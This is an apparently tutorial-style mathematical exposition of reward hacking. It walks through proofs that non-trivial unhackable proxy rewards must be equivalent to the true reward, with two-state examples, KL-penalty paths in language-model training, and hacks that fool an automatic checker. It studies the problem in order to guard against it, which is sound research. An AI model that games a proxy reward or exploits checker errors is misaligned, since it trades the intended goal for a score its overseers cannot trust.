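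In the two-state environment we can write the map out in full. The policy (p, q) lands at the point

x = q(1 + 2p)/(2 + p − q), y = p(3 − 2q)/(2 + p − q).

The square of policies bends into the quadrilateral, with its corners landing on the quadrilateral's corners, and a small disc inside the square becomes a small patch inside the quadrilateral.

The topology is convenient but not strictly necessary. Karwowski and colleagues quote a textbook theorem of Puterman that every set of numbers satisfying the flow conditions is the set of visit counts of some policy. So if we start at a point where all visit counts are positive and move a little in any direction within the slice, the new point also gives the visit counts of some policy. We can recover that policy by dividing the visit counts by the state totals. The policy changes only slightly when the visit counts do, so it stays inside the open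 set if the move is small enough.

### The proof in three steps

Let R₁ and R₂ be an unhackable pair of non-trivial rewards on a policy set that contains an open set. Skalse and colleagues show that any two policies tied under R₁ are also tied under R₂. By symmetry, the two rewards have exactly the same ties. So if one reward ranks a policy strictly above another, the other reward can't tie them, and it can't reverse them because an unhackable pair has no inversions. The rewards are therefore equivalent.

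*Step 1: make a small copy of the tie.* Let f and f′ be the visit counts of two policies in the set that are tied under R₁. They may lie far from the open set, so choose a point c in the region that the open set fills, and shrink f and f′ towards it:

g = c + δ(f − c), g′ = c + δ(f′ − c).

For a small enough positive δ, both g and g′ lie inside the region, so both are the visit counts of actual policies. The difference g′ − g is δ times f′ − f, so it is shorter than f′ − f and points in the same direction.

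The second step is to compare the contours of the two returns through g. Let H₁ be the set of points in the slice with the same J₁ as g, and H₂ the set with the same J₂ as g. Because the returns are linear and non-trivial, each set is a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the slice. In the two-state environment, each is a straight line through g. If the two lines differed, they would cross at g and divide the region around it into four wedges. Both returns would be higher than at g in one wedge and lower in the opposite wedge. In each of the other two, one return would be higher and the other lower. The region around g is open, so these last two wedges would contain the visit counts of actual policies, and any such policy would form an inversion with the policy at g. The rewards are unhackable, so H₁ and H₂ must coincide.

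Step 3 shows that f and f′, which have the same J₁, also have the same J₂. By linearity, the J₁ difference between g and g′ is δ times the difference between f and f′, so it is zero and g′ lies on H₁. Then g′ must also lie on H₂, so g and g′ have the same J₂. Their J₂ difference is likewise δ times that between f and f′, and dividing by δ shows that the latter is zero.

An example shows what happens when the rewards are not equivalent. In the two-state environment, let the true reward be (0, 3, 2, 2) and keep (0, 3, 2, 1) as the proxy, so that they differ only in the reward for staying in state 1. The four deterministic policies form no inversion:

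| Policy | True return | Proxy return |
|---|---|---|
| π00 | 1 | 1 |
| π01 | 2 | 1 |
| π11 | 4.5 | 3 |
| π10 | 5 | 5 |

In the coordinates of the plane, the true return is 1 + x + 4y and the proxy return is 1 + 4y. The proxy ties π00, at (0, 0), with π01, at (1, 0), but the true reward does not. If c = (0.5, 0.5), the point for the policy that chooses every action with equal probability, and δ = 0.1, the small copies of the tied policies lie at (0.45, 0.45) and (0.55, 0.45). They have the same proxy return, but their true returns differ by 0.1. Suppose the left-hand point moves up slightly, to (0.45, 0.46). Its proxy return is then 2.84, higher than the right-hand point's 2.80, but its true return is 3.29, lower than the right-hand point's 3.35. The tie at the edge of the quadrilateral therefore leads to an inversion near the centre.

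The proxy's contours are horizontal lines, while the true reward's contours slope gently downwards. They cross at the same angle everywhere, so there is an inversion near every policy inside the quadrilateral. More generally, two linear functions on a region with volume either rise in exactly the same direction and agree everywhere, or they conflict near every point, so choosing a smaller region does not help. A trivial reward avoids this conflict only because it is constant.

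### What an equivalent proxy may change

Since only equivalent proxies pass (apart from trivial ones), a designer needs to know how far such a proxy can differ from the true reward. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave a complete answer. Two reward functions order all stationary policies identically exactly when some combination of three changes turns one into the other:

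- multiplying every reward by the same positive number
- potential shaping
- changing how the reward depends on the next state while keeping its average for each state and action.

The last change has no effect on R(s,a), which is defined here as an average over the next state. The list omits adding a constant to every reward because that is shaping with the same potential in every state.

If two linear functions put the points of a region in the same order, then one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant, so J₂ = kJ₁ + b with k > 0. Skalse and Abate then show that rewards with identical returns can differ only by shaping whose average starting potential is zero and by changes in how the reward depends on the next state. They prove this by counting dimensions. The reward vectors that give the same returns form a space of |S|−1 dimensions, and shaping accounts for all of them.

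This gives a direct test for the set of all stationary policies. Suppose the true reward R₁ is non-trivial, and look for a number k and potentials Φ such that, for every state s and action a,

R₂(s,a) = k·R₁(s,a) + γ·(average of Φ over the next state) − Φ(s).

These are |S||A| linear equations in |S|+1 unknowns. If they have a solution with k > 0, the proxy is equivalent and passes. If k = 0, the proxy is trivial and also passes. If k < 0, the proxy reverses the whole ordering. If the equations have no solution, the pair is hackable by Corollary 1.

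For example, the proxy (−0.5, 4.5, 5.5, 4.5) passes, although it looks little like the true reward (0, 3, 2, 2). It is twice the true reward plus the shaping terms (−0.5, −1.5, 1.5, 0.5), and its returns for π00, π01, π11 and π10 are 2, 4, 9 and 10, double the true ones. The proxy (0, 3, 2, 1) matches the true reward in three of four entries but fails.

In most environments, equivalent proxies are a vanishingly small fraction of all possible proxies. With ten states and four actions, a reward table has 40 entries. A proxy equivalent to a given true reward has only 11 free numbers (ten potentials and one scale), so the other 29 entries have to match exactly.

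### A second proof from slopes

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, published in May 2026, proves the same theorem in the space of policies, where returns are curved, by comparing the directions in which the two returns increase. The proof does not place the returns on a common slice of visit counts.

The proof starts from the fact that the return is a rational function of the action probabilities, meaning a ratio of two polynomials. To see why, write V(s) for the expected discounted reward from state s onwards. It equals the expected reward now plus γ times the average V of the next state. With one such equation per state, the values V(s) solve a system of linear equations whose coefficients depend on the action probabilities. Cramer's rule, a standard formula for solving linear systems, expresses each V(s) as a ratio of determinants. The denominator is never zero when γ is below 1.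 For the proxy (0, 3, 2, 1) in the two-state environment, the return is

J = 1 + 4p(3 − 2q)/(2 + p − q).

Rational functions of this kind are smooth, and one that is zero throughout a small open region is zero everywhere. A function's behavior on a small open set of policies therefore constrains its behavior on the whole space.

At each policy, a return has a *gradient*, which lists how fast the return changes as each free probability increases. The gradient points in the direction that raises the return fastest. Two non-zero gradients can be related in three ways.

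If the gradients of J₁ and J₂ are not parallel, moving in some direction increases J₁ and decreases J₂. A small step in that direction and a small step the opposite way give two policies that form an inversion. If the gradients point in opposite directions, a small step along either one increases one function and decreases the other, which also gives an inversion. An open set has room for these steps around each of its policies.

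The remaining possibility is that the gradients point in the same direction at every policy in the open set. The paper shows that J₁ and J₂ are then equivalent on the whole policy set. By rigidity, the gradients are parallel at every policy that takes all actions with positive probability. To switch from the same direction to opposite directions, one gradient would have to be zero at some policy in between, and neither is ever zero among these policies. The gradients therefore point in the same direction at all of them.

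Now take two of these policies with the same J₁. The policies that share this value form a connected set, because their visit counts form a flat slice of a convex region. A path therefore connects the two policies without changing J₁. J₂ cannot change along this path either, because its gradient is parallel to that of J₁. So J₁ determines J₂, and J₂ rises whenever J₁ does. Policies that give some actions zero probability are limits of the others, and the paper extends the result to them by continuity.

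At the policy p = q = 0.5 in the last example, the gradient is (3, −1) for the proxy return and (3.25, 0.25) for the true return, and these are not parallel. Lowering q, the probability of staying in state 1, from 0.5 to 0.4 produces an inversion, since the proxy return rises from 3.00 to 3.10 while the true return falls from 3.50 to 3.48.

### Two models of the world under one reward

The proof by slopes is longer, but it also covers errors in a *transition model*, the estimated probabilities of moving from one state to another that an agent often uses to plan. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* keeps the reward function fixed and compares two transition models. It calls them *exploitable* if some policy is strictly better than another under one model and strictly worse under the other. An agent could then improve in simulation while getting worse in reality.

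The short proof works unchanged for policies with memory, because the return of m(λ) is still a weighted average of the best and worst returns. The proof with two hyperplanes does not carry over, because it relies on each policy having one set of visit counts that determines both returns. Under two transition models, the same policy has two sets of visit counts, so there is no common region in which to compare contours. The return is also not linear in the transition probabilities, because their effects compound from step to step.

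The comparison of gradients uses the policy space that the two models share. It shows that two non-trivial, non-equivalent transition models are exploitable on any policy set that contains an open set. This result is a direct counterpart of Theorem 1, which is the special case where the rewards differ and the transitions stay the same.

An example from the paper shows why the policy set needs volume here too. It compares two models with three states, a reward of 1 for each step spent in state s₀, a discount factor of 0.9 and a uniformly random start. Action a₀ leads to s₀ more often than action a₁ does. The second model is the same as the first except for a 30 percent chance of jumping to a random state. The policy set contains only policies that take a₀ with the same probability θ in every state. The return rises with θ in both models, so they are equivalent on this set.

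But these policies form a curve in a three-dimensional space, and the agreement does not extend to all stationary policies. Near the policy that always takes a₁, a small increase in the probability of a₀ in state s₁ raises the return about 0.30 times as much as the same increase in s₂ under the first model, but about 0.51 times as much under the blended one. So if a policy takes a₀ only rarely, raising its probability slightly in s₁ and lowering it by 0.4 times that amount in s₂ reduces the return under the first model and increases it under the blended one.

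## Which restrictions on an infinite policy set help

Leaving policies out of the set can remove inversions but cannot create them, because an inversion is a pair of policies in the set. A designer may expect training never to produce most of these policies. A competent learner does not end up cleaning rooms at random, for example, so inversions among such policies may not matter. But if the remaining set still contains an open set, Theorem 1 applies to it, and only equivalent or trivial pairs of reward functions pass the test.

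### Near-optimal and near-deterministic policies

A designer who trusts the algorithm to find good policies might consider only those whose return is at most ε below the best possible, which Skalse and colleagues call *ε-suboptimal*. If the algorithm nearly always takes its preferred action, the designer might instead consider only the *δ-deterministic* policies, which in every state take some action with probability at least δ. Corollary 2 of the paper shows that neither restriction helps, because for any ε above 0 and any δ below 1, two rewards that are unhackable and non-trivial on one of these sets are equivalent on it.

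We can prove this for δ-deterministic policies by making a deterministic policy choose uniformly at random with a small probability η. With two actions, δ = 0.9 and η = 0.1, the new policy takes its main action with probability 0.95 and the other with probability 0.05. Changing these probabilities by less than 0.05 keeps the first above 0.9 and the second above 0, so the set contains every policy close to this one. In general, any positive η below 1−δ works. The corollary is correct, but the appendix by Skalse and colleagues gives the condition as δ < η < 1, which looks like a slip. With δ = 0.9 and two actions, that condition would put the main action's probability below 0.55.

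The proof for ε-suboptimal policies relies on returns changing continuously with the action probabilities. Adding a little randomness to an optimal policy lowers its return by less than ε, and the total loss stays below ε after any further change that is small enough.

A small ε also does not guarantee that the remaining inversions are small. In the cleaning robot example with true reward [1, 1, 1] and proxy [1, 1, 0], the best proxy return is 2, so ε = 0.1 keeps only policies with a proxy return of at least 1.9. One of these policies cleans the attic and the bedroom with probability 0.95 each and always cleans the kitchen, for a proxy return of 1.9 and a true return of 2.9. Another always cleans the attic and the bedroom but never the kitchen, for a return of 2 under both rewards. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy return by 0.1 and lowers the true return by 0.9.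 Repeating this construction with a smaller ε gives a larger loss, which approaches 1 as ε approaches 0, because the proxy ignores the kitchen however well the robot cleans the other rooms.

If ε instead measured the distance from the best *true* return, switching between policies in the set could lower the true return by at most ε, but a designer who could identify those policies would have little need for a proxy.

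### Policies close to a base policy

Designers often start from a policy they already trust and limit how far training can move from it. Suppose they allow only policies whose action probabilities differ from the base policy's by at most some fixed amount. This set also contains an open set, however small the amount. This is true even if the base policy is deterministic, and so at a corner of the policy space, because the set includes slightly randomised versions of it that can change a little in any direction without leaving the set.

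In the earlier two-state inversion, the true reward is (0, 3, 2, 2), the proxy is (0, 3, 2, 1), and the base policy chooses every action with equal probability. Lowering the probability of staying in state 1 from 0.5 to 0.49, instead of to 0.4, still raises the proxy return and lowers the true return, but the loss in true return is only about a tenth as large. A smaller neighbourhood around the base policy makes the inversions smaller, but some remain however small the neighbourhood is.

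Shrinking a policy set can still help. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) includes a short proof that the worst gap between proxy and true reward in a set of policies is never larger than the worst gap in a bigger set that contains it. The proof requires one set to contain the other, and staying closer to the base policy is not enough. The paper's counterexample has three possible outputs, a true reward of 0 for all of them, and a proxy that wrongly gives the second output a reward of 1. A set that moves slightly from the base policy towards the second output has a larger gap than one that moves far from the base policy, away from that output.

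Language-model training usually measures how close two policies are by their Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when the policies are identical and grows as their probabilities diverge. A small KL divergence limits how much the probability of any event can change. For example, by Pinsker's inequality, a divergence of 0.02 allows a change of at most 0.1. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) applies this kind of reasoning to models that learn from an automatic checker of their answers. If the base policy rarely exploits the checker's errors, a policy close to it also rarely does. However, the KL penalty doesn't depend on which answers are correct, so it cannot steer the model from wrong answers that the checker accepts towards right ones.

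A penalty strong enough to stop a hack may also stop real improvement. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tests this in four gridworlds, small environments made of square cells. In each, the researchers trained a safe base policy, a policy that hacks the observed reward, and a policy that optimises the true reward. They then looked for a penalty weight that would rank the true-reward policy first. The weight had to be small enough for that policy's gain over the base policy to exceed its penalty, and large enough to cancel any advantage the hacking policy had in observed reward. In many cases no such weight existed.

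Some definitions of reward hacking include a base policy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* points out that a condition on the states and actions this policy visits leaves the proxy unconstrained on those it doesn't visit.

### Why a tiny open set settles the whole ordering

A neighbourhood of policies too small to matter in practice can still determine how two rewards rank policies far outside it, because returns are linear in the visit counts. The returns of a few policies in the neighbourhood are therefore enough to calculate the return of every other policy.

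In the plane of the two-state environment, the policies at (0.5, 0.5), (0.51, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.51) have returns of 3.50, 3.51 and 3.54 under the true reward (0, 3, 2, 2), so the return rises by 1 per unit of x and 4 per unit of y. The policy π11 is far away, at (1.5, 0.5), but its return must be 3.50 + 1 = 4.50, which matches the value calculated directly earlier.

If two returns increase in the same direction within the small neighbourhood, they therefore increase in the same direction everywhere. A designer who wants a proxy to pass on that neighbourhood has to rank all policies correctly, including those that training will never approach.

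### Blocking actions

Forbidding an action entirely does not leave an open set of policies, although requiring it to be rare does. Every permitted policy then gives the action probability 0, and every neighbourhood of such a policy contains forbidden policies that occasionally take the action. Theorem 1 therefore does not apply to the permitted policies as a subset of the policies in the original environment.

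Theorem 1 does apply once we delete the blocked actions and any states the agent can no longer reach. The permitted policies are then all the policies of a smaller environment. (States may now have different numbers of actions, but the proof still works.) To pass the test, two rewards that are non-trivial on the permitted policies must order those policies identically, but they may differ in any way on what the agent cannot do. This follows from Theorem 1, although it is not among the paper's corollaries.

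Suppose the true reward is [1, 1, 1], the proxy is [1, 1, 0], and the owner locks the kitchen. Both rewards give the attic and the bedroom a value of 1 each, so they agree on everything the robot can still do, and the pair passes even if the robot chooses rooms at random. The pair would still pass if the proxy valued the kitchen at 100. But the best achievable true return falls from 3 to 2 because the robot can no longer clean the kitchen.

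Locking the attic instead does not help. The two rewards still rank cleaning only the kitchen and tossing a coin to decide whether to clean the bedroom in opposite orders, as they did when the coin toss was for the attic. A restriction works only if it rules out the behaviour on which the rewards disagree, so the designer must know which behaviour that is.

The restriction must also keep the robot out of the kitchen completely. Suppose the robot can get into the kitchen with probability up to 0.01 and the proxy reward for cleaning it is 100. Cleaning the attic and the bedroom for certain has a return of 2 under both rewards. Cleaning the bedroom for certain, the attic with probability 0.5 and the kitchen with probability 0.01 has a proxy return of 2.5 but a true return of 1.51.

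A KL limit can also rule out some actions entirely. If the base policy never takes some action in a state that the agent visits, any policy that takes it there has infinite divergence from the base policy, so no finite limit allows it. A KL limit doesn't completely rule out any action if the base policy gives every action some probability, as language models usually do for every possible next word.

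### Infinite sets without volume

Some infinite policy sets contain no open set even after we delete every unused action. Skalse and colleagues give two examples, one that allows a useful unhackable pair and one on which the same pair fails. Both use three policies, A, B and C. To put numbers on them, suppose an agent pulls one of three levers once, so that mixing policies simply averages their returns:

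| Policy | True return | Proxy return |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

The first example is the set that contains A and all mixtures of B and C. Every mixture has a proxy return of 0 and a true return between 0 and 1, while A has a return of 2 under both rewards. The proxy ties all the mixtures, and both rewards rank A above them, so there is no inversion. The pair passes although the proxy is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward.

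The pair fails on the set that contains B and all mixtures of A and C. A policy that chooses A with probability 0.1 and C with probability 0.9 has a return of 0.2 under both rewards. B has a higher true return, 1, but a lower proxy return, 0. The same is true for any mixture that chooses A with a probability between 0 and 0.5.

In the conference proceedings, Skalse and colleagues print the same formula for both sets, A plus the mixtures of B and C. This must be a misprint, since the same pair of rewards cannot both pass and fail on one set. The caption of the accompanying figure describes two policies, X and Y, that the proxy ranks the wrong way round, which fits B plus the mixtures of A and C. The proxy in the figure gives both B and C the true return of B, so the proxy returns of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 1. It orders the policies in the same way as the proxy in the table. If Y is B and X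 is the mixture of 0.1 A and 0.9 C, then X has a true return of 0.2 and a proxy return of 1.1, while Y has 1 under both, so the proxy wrongly ranks X above Y.

The two sets differ in the directions of the lines that join their policies. If A, B and C are drawn as the corners of a triangle, the true reward's contour through B runs to the midpoint of the side AC, because that midpoint also has a true return of 1. The proxy's contour through B runs along the side BC. Two policies form an inversion exactly when the line joining them points into the wedge between these contours. In the set with B and the side AC, all the lines from B to the half of AC nearer C point into the wedge. In the set with A and the side BC, no line joining two policies points into it.

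The impossibility result can also hold for a policy set with no volume. A circle drawn inside the triangle has no area, but the lines joining its points run in every direction. Some of these lines point into the wedge between any two sets of contours, so only trivial and equivalent pairs are unhackable on a circle.

Restricting the visit counts to a straight line allows no useful pairs either. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that if all the visit counts in a policy set lie on one line, every pair of non-trivial rewards is either equivalent or hackable. Along the line, each return rises steadily, falls steadily, or stays constant, so a proxy cannot give some policies equal returns and others different ones.

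Checking the joining lines shows whether any particular pair of rewards is hackable, but it only restates the definition geometrically. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their characterisation of infinite sets is incomplete, and the later proofs do not complete it. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, 2025) covers unhackability only for the set of all policies, and the general theorem in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* again requires an open subset.

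### A path traced by a KL penalty

One kind of infinite set without volume arises naturally in language-model training. Suppose training maximises the expected proxy reward minus β times the KL divergence from a base policy. If the base policy gives every response y a positive probability, there is exactly one optimum for each positive β:

π_β(y) = π_base(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Here r is the proxy reward and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) derives this standard formula and uses it to study hacking. As β falls from very large values towards 0, the optimal policy traces a path from near the base policy towards the responses with the highest proxy reward. With three or more possible responses, this path contains no open set.

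Suppose that for one prompt the base policy gives a correct response with probability 0.3, a hack that fools the checker with probability 0.1, and an obvious failure with probability 0.6. The checker gives 1 to the correct response and the hack, and 0 to the failure. The true reward is 1 for the correct response only. The formula multiplies the probabilities of the correct response and the hack by the same factor, so their ratio stays at three to one. *Wrong the Same Way* proves in general that, for each prompt, the share of hacks among the accepted responses is the same for every β. At β ≈ 0.56, the probabilities are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so the proxy return has risen from 0.4 to 0.8 and the true return from 0.3 to 0.6. Both returns rise along the whole path, so the rewards are equivalent on it.

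Now let the proxy give 2 to the hack, 1 to the correct response and 0 to the failure. The returns are then as follows:

| β | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| very large (base policy) | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| 0.56 | 1.50 | 0.30 |
| near 0 | near 2 | near 0 |

The pair is hackable on the whole path but unhackable on the part where β is at least 1.12, because both returns rise there. The rewards are equivalent on that part, even though they conflict elsewhere on the path. Agreement on an open set of policies extends to the other policies, but agreement on a set without volume, such as this part of the path, need not.

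Unless the proxy is constant, its return rises as β falls, so the pair passes exactly when the true return never falls along the path. Differentiating the formula shows that the true return changes with 1/β at a rate equal to the covariance of the two rewards under the current policy, so this covariance must never be negative. Checking it only under the base policy is not enough, because in the second example it starts out positive and turns negative at β ≈ 1.12.

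Real training ends near the path rather than exactly on it, and the region around the path contains an open set. In the first example, the policy with probabilities 0.58, 0.23 and 0.19 is close to the one at β ≈ 0.56. Its proxy return is higher (0.81 versus 0.80), but its true return is lower (0.58 versus 0.60). The formula also treats each prompt separately, whereas a real network shares its parameters across prompts. According to *Wrong the Same Way*, this sharing can suppress or amplify hacking.

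### Alternatives to optimising a proxy

Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers must limit the possible policies, limit the optimisation, or use methods that do not optimise a reward. They suggest imitation learning, constrained reinforcement learning, quantilizers and incentive management as alternatives. The theorem is not relevant to imitation learning that only copies demonstrations, because there is no proxy to optimise, but it is relevant if the agent infers a reward from the demonstrations and then optimises that. It is also relevant to constrained reinforcement learning, which maximises a reward subject to limits on other quantities. A limit such as "break a vase in at most one run in a hundred" usually leaves an open set of policies, while a limit of zero can work like a blocked action. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning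 Gridworld* (2026) studies the method in an environment with a deliberate gap between proxy and true reward, so its effect on that gap can be measured exactly. A quantilizer picks a policy at random from, say, the best 10 percent under the proxy. That group can contain inversions, but the quantilizer does not search within it for the highest proxy return. Limited optimisation also leaves the pair hackable and relies on stopping early enough, as at β = 1.12 in the example above. Incentive management analyses what an agent has reason to influence, which the theorem does not address. Skalse and colleagues consider rewards learned from human feedback almost certainly hackable, and recommend training policies on them in a safe, controlled setting and validating those policies before deployment.

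## Testing over a finite list of policies

Theorem 1 does not apply to a finite set of policies, because such a set contains no open set. Examples include the deterministic policies of a finite environment and a shortlist of trained agents. On a finite set, a proxy can pass the test without being trivial or equivalent to the true reward, as [1, 1, 0] did for the owner who valued all three rooms equally.

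Theorem 2 in Skalse and colleagues' paper applies to any environment, any reward function R₁, and any finite set of policies in which at least two have different visit counts. According to the published theorem, there is a non-trivial reward function R₂ that is unhackable with R₁ on this set but not equivalent to it.

This is slightly too strong. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds the missing condition that the visit counts must not all lie on one line. The paper describes the omission as a minor oversight, since most lists of policies meet the condition.

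### Why two policies are not enough

The visit counts of two policies always lie on a line. Suppose the list contains only π00 and π11 from the two-state environment. A reward that ties them is trivial on this list, so every non-trivial reward ranks one above the other. Any two non-trivial rewards are therefore equivalent if they agree on the ranking and hackable if they disagree.

Longer lists can have the same problem. For example, suppose three agents always take action 0 in state 1, and take action 1 in state 0 with probabilities 0, 0.5 and 1 respectively. Their coordinates in the plane are (0, 0), (0, 0.6) and (0, 1). Because these points lie on a line, any reward ranks the agents in this order, in the reverse order, or all equally.

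If the policies' visit counts lie on a line, the published theorem holds only when R₁ is trivial, in which case any non-trivial R₂ works. The visit counts of an environment's deterministic policies lie on a line only if the environment has one state and two actions. In every other case, |S|(|A|−1) is at least 2, so the visit counts span at least two dimensions.

### Turning a reward until two policies tie

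The proof starts from R₁, which we can assume is non-trivial, and changes it gradually into −R₁. Every return is linear in the reward, so all the returns change continuously. By the end, every strict ranking has reversed, so each strictly ranked pair of policies must have been tied at some point. A finite list has finitely many pairs, so there is a first moment at which some strictly ranked pair becomes tied. The proof takes R₂ to be the reward at that moment.

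No strict ranking of R₁ has reversed yet, so R₁ and R₂ are unhackable. At least one strict ranking has become a tie, so the two reward functions are not equivalent.

For example, let R₁ be (0, 4, 2, 2) in the two-state environment. The first two numbers are the rewards for actions 0 and 1 in state 0, and the last two are those in state 1. Now lower the reward for action 1 by t in both states:

| t | Reward | π00 | π01 | π11 | π10 |
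|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 4, 2, 2) | 1 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.5 | (0, 3.5, 2, 1.5) | 1 | 1.5 | 4 | 5.5 |
| 1 | (0, 3, 2, 1) | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 1.5 | (0, 2.5, 2, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 4.5 |

The first new tie comes at t = 1, so R₂ is (0, 3, 2, 1), the reward function that Skalse and colleagues use as their example. Beyond t = 1, π01 falls below π00 and the pair becomes hackable. To finish the path, we can continue to t = 6, where the reward is (0, −2, 2, −4), and then go straight to −R₁.

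We still have to check that R₂ is not trivial. The path from R₁ to −R₁ must avoid the trivial rewards. The straight path fails because it passes through the zero reward, where all the policies tie at once. Whether another path can avoid the trivial rewards depends on how many dimensions they fill.

The published proof by Skalse and colleagues undercounts the dimensions of the set of trivial rewards. A reward is trivial on the list if every policy has the same return c. If the list has d linearly independent vectors of visit counts, fixing c imposes d equations on the |S||A| entries of the reward, which leaves |S||A|−d dimensions. The proof uses this number, but c can take any value, which adds one more dimension. With two policies, d is 2, so the trivial rewards fill |S||A|−1 dimensions and split the space of rewards in two. R₁ is on one side and −R₁ is on the other, so every path between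 them passes through a trivial reward.

If the list contains three policies whose visit counts do not lie on a line, the differences between the first policy's visit counts and those of the other two are linearly independent. A trivial reward must be orthogonal to both differences, so the trivial rewards fill at most |S||A|−2 dimensions. A path can then go around them, as it can go around a thin pole in a room.

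Ties in R₁ may break along the path, which is harmless because breaking a tie doesn't reverse a strict ranking. Suppose the true reward for the cleaning robot is [1, 1, 1] and we gradually lower the kitchen's value. The tie between cleaning only the attic and cleaning only the kitchen breaks immediately. No strict ranking becomes a tie until the kitchen's value reaches 0, which gives the proxy [1, 1, 0]. A simplification is harder to find because it must keep the ties of the true reward.

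The proof needs a finite list because an infinite list may have no first tie. Over all stochastic policies, any change in the reward's direction, however small, reverses some pairs that are nearly tied under R₁.

The theorem has no counterpart for errors in a transition model. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives an example with two states, an equal chance of starting in each, and a reward of 1 for taking action 0 in state 0 or action 1 in state 1. The list contains π00, π01 and π10. Whatever the transition probabilities, π01 earns 1 at every step and π10 earns nothing. The policy π00 earns 1 in state 0 and 0 in state 1, and can start in either, so its return lies strictly between the other two. All transition models therefore order the list in the same way, so every unexploitable pair is also equivalent. Unlike a reward, a transition model has no negative to move towards, because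 probabilities cannot be negative. The paper leaves open which conditions would guarantee a useful pair of transition models.

### The twelve orderings of the two-state environment

Four policies have 4! = 24 strict orderings. Skalse and colleagues found by computer that rewards can produce only 12 of them in the two-state environment. They released software that calculates which orderings rewards can produce for any given environment and list of policies.

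We can find the missing 12 by hand from the quadrilateral that the four policies form in the plane. Its diagonals cross at (0.75, 0.25), which is halfway between π00 and π11 and also three quarters of the way from π10 to π01. Because returns are linear in the visit counts, every reward satisfies

½·J(π00) + ½·J(π11) = ¾·J(π01) + ¼·J(π10).

For R₁ both sides are 3, and for R₂ both are 2. The equation rules out the eight orderings in which π00 and π11 both rank above or both rank below the other two policies. It also makes π01 a third as far from the common value as π10 is, which rules out the four orderings in which π01 is first or last and π10 is between π00 and π11, leaving 12 orderings.

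Those 12 orderings fit around a circle. In the coordinates of the plane, a reward orders the policies according to its two slopes, a per unit of x and b per unit of y. Only the direction of the point (a, b) matters, since doubling both slopes changes no ranking. Each of the six pairs of policies ties in two opposite directions. For example, π00 and π01 tie when a = 0, which is to say at 90° and 270°. This gives 12 boundaries and 12 sectors, with one ordering in each sector. Half of the circle looks like this:

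| Direction of (a, b) | Ordering | Tie at the upper boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 0° to 45° | π00 < π10 < π01 < π11 | π10 = π01 |
| 45° to 72° | π00 < π01 < π10 < π11 | π10 = π11 |
| 72° to 90° | π00 < π01 < π11 < π10 | π00 = π01 |
| 90° to 108° | π01 < π00 < π11 < π10 | π00 = π11 |
| 108° to 135° | π01 < π11 < π00 < π10 | π01 = π11 |
| 135° to 180° | π11 < π01 < π00 < π10 | π00 = π10 |

The other half contains the same orderings reversed. At the boundary between two neighbouring orderings, the two policies that swap places have equal returns.

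R₁ has slopes 1 and 5, so its direction is about 79° and it lies in the third sector. R₂ has slopes 0 and 4 and lies on that sector's upper boundary, at 90°. The lower boundary is at 72°, where π10 and π11 tie. The reward (0, 2, 2, 2) lies on this lower boundary and gives π00, π01, π11 and π10 returns of 1, 2, 4 and 4. Any reward beyond either boundary strictly reverses R₁'s ranking of at least one pair of policies. So the only rewards that are unhackable with R₁ are trivial rewards, rewards equivalent to R₁, and those on the two boundaries of its sector.

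The same holds for the other 11 strict orderings. The paper's main text can be read as allowing only one such tie per ordering, but its appendix lists both. A reward cannot tie exactly three of the four policies, because no three lie on a line, and a linear function with equal values at three such points is constant on the whole plane.

There are 24 non-trivial orderings, including those with one tie, and they form 276 pairs of different orderings. Of these pairs, 36 are unhackable. In 24 of them, a strict ordering is paired with a tied ordering on its boundary, and in the other 12, two neighbouring tied orderings are paired.

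Longer lists have narrower sectors. *The Number of Linearly Inducible Orderings of Points in d-Space* (Cover, 1967) counts the orderings that linear functions can produce on points in general position in any number of dimensions. A list of n policies has n(n−1)/2 pairs. In a plane, if no two of the lines joining the policies are parallel, each pair adds two boundaries, which makes n(n−1) sectors. A hundred policies would give 9,900 sectors with an average width of less than 0.04°. Over all stochastic policies, the case Theorem 1 describes, pairs of policies differ in every direction, so each sector shrinks to a single direction.

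### How little randomness undoes a pass

Suppose R₁ is the true reward and R₂ is the proxy. The pair passes the test on the four deterministic policies, but the proxy gives π00 and π01 the same return, while their true returns are 1 and 2.

Suppose the agent follows π00, except that in state 0 it takes action 1 with probability p. This policy's point in the plane is (0, 3p/(2+p)), so its true return is 1 + 15p/(2+p) and its proxy return is 1 + 12p/(2+p).

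| Policy | True return | Proxy return |
|---|---|---|
| π01 | 2 | 1 |
| p = 0.1 | 1.71 | 1.57 |
| p ≈ 0.069 | 1.50 | 1.40 |
| p = 0.01 | 1.07 | 1.06 |
| p = 0.001 | 1.007 | 1.006 |
| p = 0 (π00) | 1 | 1 |

With p ≈ 0.069, the agent has a higher proxy return than π01 but a lower true return, so the two policies form an inversion. The same is true for any p between 0 and 1/7, because the proxy return stays above 1 and the true return stays below 2.

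The inversion gets worse as the policy becomes less random. Switching from π01 to the policy with p = 0.1 lowers the true return by 0.29, while switching to the one with p = 0.001 lowers it by 0.99. At p = 0 the loss reaches 1, but the pair passes the test because the switch no longer raises the proxy return. Ties count as safe, even though an agent trained on this proxy could drift from π01 to π00 and lose half its true return without changing its proxy return.

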